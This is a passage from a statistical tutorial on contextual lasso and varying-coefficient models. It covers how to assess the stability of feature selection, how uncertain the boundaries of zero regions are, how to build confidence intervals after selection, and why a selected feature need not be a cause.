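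Thompson and colleagues tested sensitivity to the random seed on ten simulated datasets. They trained two contextual lassos from different starting weights and measured the Hamming distance between their selections, which is the number of features that one selects and the other doesn't, divided by the number of candidates. Instability was highest with small samples and many features. With 50 explanatory and five contextual features, it was almost zero at 10,000 cases.

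They call that a typical size for their real datasets, but the comparison favours the method. The simulated cases were independent, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5. The Parkinson's recordings come from only 42 people, and room temperatures in one house can be much more strongly correlated. The experiment also didn't test how much the selected features change with a new sample, because both networks were trained on the same data.

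The Hamming distance makes sparse models look more stable than they are. Suppose two fits choose features {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 5} out of 50. They disagree only about features 2 and 3, so the distance is 2/50 = 0.04, which looks excellent. Yet they share only two of the four features that either one chose. Even two lists of three features with nothing in common would have a distance of just 0.12. Thompson and colleagues noticed a related effect in their results with 50 features, where the smallest samples gave models that were more stable because they were very sparse.

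Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of stability and found that none had all five of the properties they consider essential. The Hamming distance lacks only one, a correction for the agreement that random lists would reach by chance. Their own measure is

Φ = 1 − (average of sⱼ² over the d features) / [ (k/d)(1 − k/d) ], with sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

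where M is the number of fits, pⱼ is the share of them that select feature j, and k is the average number of selected features. The denominator is the average variance to expect from random lists of the same lengths, so Φ is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones.

In the example, features 2 and 3 each have p = 0.5 and s² = 0.5, and the other 48 have s² = 0. The average s² is 0.02, the denominator is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, and Φ is 0.65. With only five candidate features, the same two lists would give Φ = 0.17, because two lists of three features chosen from five overlap a lot by chance. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, where values below 0.40 count as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. They also derive confidence intervals for Φ, which are worth reporting if M is small.

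An analyst should compute the stability measure Φ separately in each context. Φ is undefined in contexts where every refit selects no features, as might happen at 3 am. A Hamming distance averaged over all hours would count those hours as perfect agreement and hide unstable selection at dinnertime.

### Look for correlated features that swap places

At 7 pm in the table, the living-room and hall temperatures have shares of 0.54 and 0.46. If nearly every refit contains exactly one of them, the model needs one of these temperatures, but the data aren't enough to determine which. A single fit may then use the hall sensor at 6 pm and the living-room sensor at 7 pm.

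A suspicious switch can be tested by replacing the sensor selected at 7 pm with the one selected at 6 pm, refitting the 7 pm model's coefficients, and comparing the two models' losses on held-out data. If the losses barely differ, the switch isn't meaningful. Reversing a real switch should reduce accuracy, and the switch should appear at about the same hour in most of the resampled refits.

Stability measures can be adjusted to give credit when one fit replaces a feature with a similar one. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several such measures. Across all 16,384 possible pairs of lists from seven features, the adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. A model that scores badly on an unadjusted measure but well on an adjusted one is mostly swapping near-duplicates, which is a much smaller problem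 than choosing unrelated features each time.

Thompson and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the squared coefficients, which makes the list of selected features more stable but not more correct. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98, and only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. With no lasso penalty and unlimited data, adding 0.25 times the sum of the squared coefficients to half the mean squared error gives coefficients of 0.42 and 0.38. Both features now appear in nearly every refit, including the one that has no effect.

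Grouping is less misleading if the features measure roughly the same thing. With the grouped contextual lasso, a reader can treat "downstairs temperature" as one item. But the groups have to be fixed in advance and can't overlap, so two sensors whose readings move together only at night would have to be grouped all day. Averaging the two readings is simpler than grouping them, and it shortens the list of features.

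### Plot the coefficients and inspect the boundaries

With one or two contextual features, an analyst can plot every coefficient as a curve or a map. With more, each plot has to vary one contextual feature and hold the others fixed. The boundaries where a feature enters or leaves the model are worth inspecting, because two almost identical cases on either side get different explanations.

How well the data determine a boundary depends on how steeply the network's output crosses the threshold. Let z run from 0 to 1 for ages 30 to 80, with a threshold of 1:

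| Network output | Feature leaves at | After a refit raises the output by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 4z | age 55 | age 57.5 |
| 1.25 − 0.5z | age 55 | age 75 |

The refit moves the second boundary by twenty years, although it changes the coefficient by at most 0.2. Predictions would hardly differ, but "cholesterol matters until 55" and "cholesterol matters until 75" mean very different things to a doctor.

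Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous Selection and Inference for Varying Coefficients With Zero Regions*, compute confidence intervals for the boundaries of zero regions, the ranges of context where a feature's coefficient is zero. They model each coefficient as a soft-thresholded spline of one contextual feature, refit the model to resampled data, and compute the intervals from the spread of the estimated boundaries. In simulations with 200 to 1,000 cases, the coverage of these intervals approached 95% as the sample grew, but they haven't proved that this must happen. They also warn that the method may do worse when a coefficient drops steeply to zero.

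An analyst can test any contextual model by shifting the context of each test case by an amount too small to matter, such as one street or fifteen minutes, and recording whether the list of selected features and the prediction change. If the list changes for many cases but the predictions don't, the explanations near the boundaries are arbitrary. If the predictions jump as well, the cause may be hard regions or a relaxed fit, in which a feature can enter at full size. For cases close to a boundary, the analyst can print the neighbouring list beside the main one.

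### Count the data behind each context

The standard error of a coefficient grows as contexts get rarer. For the kernel-type estimators that Peng and colleagues study, the variance at a context z is proportional to

σ² / (n h f(z))

where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of cases, h the bandwidth and f(z) the density of cases around z. If the density is a tenth as high, the standard error is about three times as large. A neural network has no such simple formula, but it can't escape the shortage of data.

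Yang, Pan and colleagues related the preoperative opioid use of 27,367 surgical patients to pain, health and other features, with body mass index as the context. An ordinary spline fit implied that above an index of 43, patients in worse general health took fewer opioids, which the researchers considered biologically implausible. Their own method estimated a coefficient of zero for general health in that range. This is more plausible, but the interval for where the zero region starts was wide because few patients had an index above 40. The researchers advise caution in concluding that a zero region exists when the intervals for its two ends overlap.

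The contextual lasso's Parkinson's model is a more extreme case. It used a measure of speech noise for women of 75 but not for women of 70. If the 14 women in the data had the same age distribution as all the participants, only about three or four of them were over 70. Thousands of recordings can't make up for having so few women, so a small number of independent people, sites or days near the context is a warning sign.

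The network's coefficients can be strange outside the training range. Thompson and colleagues use rectified linear units, so the output is made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the training data. In the earlier example, the output is 3 − 4z and the threshold is 1, so the feature drops out at z = 0.5. If the training data end at z = 1 and a new case has z = 1.5, the output is −3 and the coefficient is −2, so the feature comes back with the opposite sign.

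Checking the range of each contextual feature would catch that case but miss others. For example, the sine and cosine of the month always lie between −1 and 1, even for a month that the data don't cover. A better check measures the distance from a new context to its nearest training contexts and flags the new context if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training data. For flagged contexts, the model can fall back on the ordinary lasso or give no list of features.

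The analyst can also simulate new contexts by leaving out a block of existing ones, such as one district, refitting the model, and comparing the features it selects for that block with the original selections. If they differ greatly, the analyst shouldn't use the model to explain cases from districts outside the training data.

### Why ordinary intervals fail after selection

Selection tends to keep features with large estimates, and some of those estimates are large by chance. Suppose a feature has no effect, its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and the method keeps it only if the estimate is beyond ±0.2. The usual 95% interval is the estimate ±0.196, so it excludes the true value of zero whenever the method keeps the feature. The interval's coverage when the feature is selected is therefore 0% instead of 95%.

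Real methods are less extreme. Spuck, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for tree-structured varying coefficients*, studied a model in which a small tree divides the cases into regions for each feature, and every region has its own coefficient. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting. In the simplest, the outcome was 0.25x₁ plus noise and no coefficient varied. With 200 cases, the method still made 0.63 false splits per dataset on average. These are the coverage rates of three kinds of 95% interval, with a noise standard deviation of 1:

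| Setting | Ordinary | Calibrated by bootstrap | Bootstrap that rebuilds the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effect, 200 cases | 83.3% | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Constant effect, 1,000 cases | 90.0% | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| Varying effect, 200 cases | 79.5% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Varying effect, 1,000 cases | 86.5% | 91.1% | 96.3% |

The method in the last column draws new outcomes from the fitted model, keeping the features unchanged, and builds new trees for each artificial dataset. It then averages each new coefficient function over the cases in an original region and takes the middle 95% of those averages. Reusing the original trees would be faster but would leave out the uncertainty about where the splits belong.

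A coefficient's meaning depends on the other features in the model, so selecting different features changes the quantity being estimated. Spuck and colleagues' intervals are for the best coefficients given the selected structure, which equal the true effects only if that structure is right.

For the ordinary lasso, *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) derives confidence intervals from the distribution of the estimates among datasets that would lead to the same selection. This works because a set of linear inequalities in the outcomes describes those datasets. The intervals have exact coverage but are often very wide, according to *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*. For the trees, Spuck and colleagues judged the approach impractical because, with 20 features and 1,000 cases, the first split alone would take 380,000 inequalities.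 For a network trained from random starting weights, no such set of inequalities exists.

Splitting the data avoids the problem. The analyst fits the contextual model on one half, picks a region and its selected features, and then runs least squares on the cases from that region in the other half. The ordinary confidence intervals are valid because the second half wasn't used for selection, provided that no patient or site is in both halves. They are intervals for the single set of coefficients that best fits the whole region. Each step has only half the data, so the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide.

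### Intervals for whole coefficient functions

Intervals that are reliable for each context separately can be unreliable for the whole curve. If 24 hourly intervals each have 95% coverage and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them contain the true value is only 29%. The simultaneous bands of Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem, but the intervals from sparseVCBART don't. *Post-selection inference on high-dimensional varying-coefficient quantile regression model* (2020) constructs simultaneous bands for coefficients that change over time, and these bands remain valid even if the method selected the wrong features.

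Yang, Pan and colleagues designed intervals for coefficients that may be exactly zero. If the estimated probability of a nonzero coefficient is at most 5%, the 95% interval contains only 0. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the spline's value is 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the probability is about 1%, so the interval contains only 0. With a standard error of 0.6, it is about 14%, so the interval also includes other values. The interval can therefore distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

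For neural coefficient functions, the best-developed theory covers averages. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) trains networks that output coefficients, much like a dense contextual linear model, and gets valid intervals for quantities such as the average coefficient. Simply averaging the network's coefficients isn't enough. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) explains that this requires strong conditions that deep networks are unlikely to meet. The method therefore corrects each case's coefficient with its prediction error. For squared error, the corrected value is

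β̂ⱼ(z) + [Λ(z)⁻¹ x]ⱼ · (y − xᵀβ̂(z)), with Λ(z) = E[x xᵀ | z]

If a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1, its true coefficient is 1, and the network outputs 0.8, the correction averages 0.2 and brings the average estimate to 1. The analyst fits the networks on some cases, computes the corrected values on others, and builds an ordinary confidence interval from the mean and spread of those values.

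This could give an interval for the average value of an elevator across the outer districts of Beijing, if the analyst chose those districts beforehand. The interval can't show that the value is zero at any particular address, because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. The theory also doesn't cover the contextual lasso's projection layer.

Inference at a single context is much harder, since a network can be accurate on average and still be badly biased at one point. The work from 2025 and 2026 chips away at this:

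- *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) trains many networks on random subsets of the data and uses their variation to build intervals for the expected outcome of a given case. They don't apply to the coefficients.
- *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) adds what it calls reproduction intervals, which predict where a refit on new data would land. They are √2 times as wide as the interval for the true value, because both fits have errors.
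- *Deep Bootstrap* (2026) generates artificial outcomes with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its intervals for the regression function have correct coverage in large samples only under an additional consistency condition.

*Beyond Consistency* (March 2026) still described inference for deep networks as underdeveloped and named bias at single points as one of the obstacles. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression*, from November, reports bootstrap intervals but acknowledges that it does not prove them valid, and warns that bias from regularization and a small number of refits can distort them. The same warning applies to bootstrapping a contextual lasso. The spread of the refits is worth reporting as a measure of stability, but not as a 95% interval.

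### A selected feature need not be a cause

A feature can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the outcome. Suppose a hidden factor u drives both the feature x and the outcome y, with x = u + noise and y = u + noise, where the two noises are independent and have variance 1. Changing x does nothing to y. In a context where u has variance 4, the least-squares coefficient of x is 4/5 = 0.8. In a context where u has variance 0.05, it is about 0.05, and a modest penalty removes it. With enough data, every refit would select x in the first context and drop it in the second, although the contexts differ only in how much u varies.

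Thompson and colleagues come close to a causal reading of their news data when they write that a short list of features lets an editor focus on the few changes needed to make an article more popular. If articles with more images do better, that may be because editors commission more images for stories they already expect to succeed. Adding images to a dull story might then achieve nothing. The opioid study is similarly ambiguous, since patients who were less satisfied with life took more opioids, and either could lead to the other.

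If an experiment randomizes a feature, the feature's coefficient can be read as a causal effect. The canvassing trial that Ghosh and colleagues analysed randomly assigned voters to different kinds of conversation, so the coefficient functions of the two treatments estimate effects. The trial did not randomize the contextual features. If a conversation works better in one region than in another, a campaign can use the model to decide where to send its canvassers, but the model doesn't show that anything about the region itself causes the difference.
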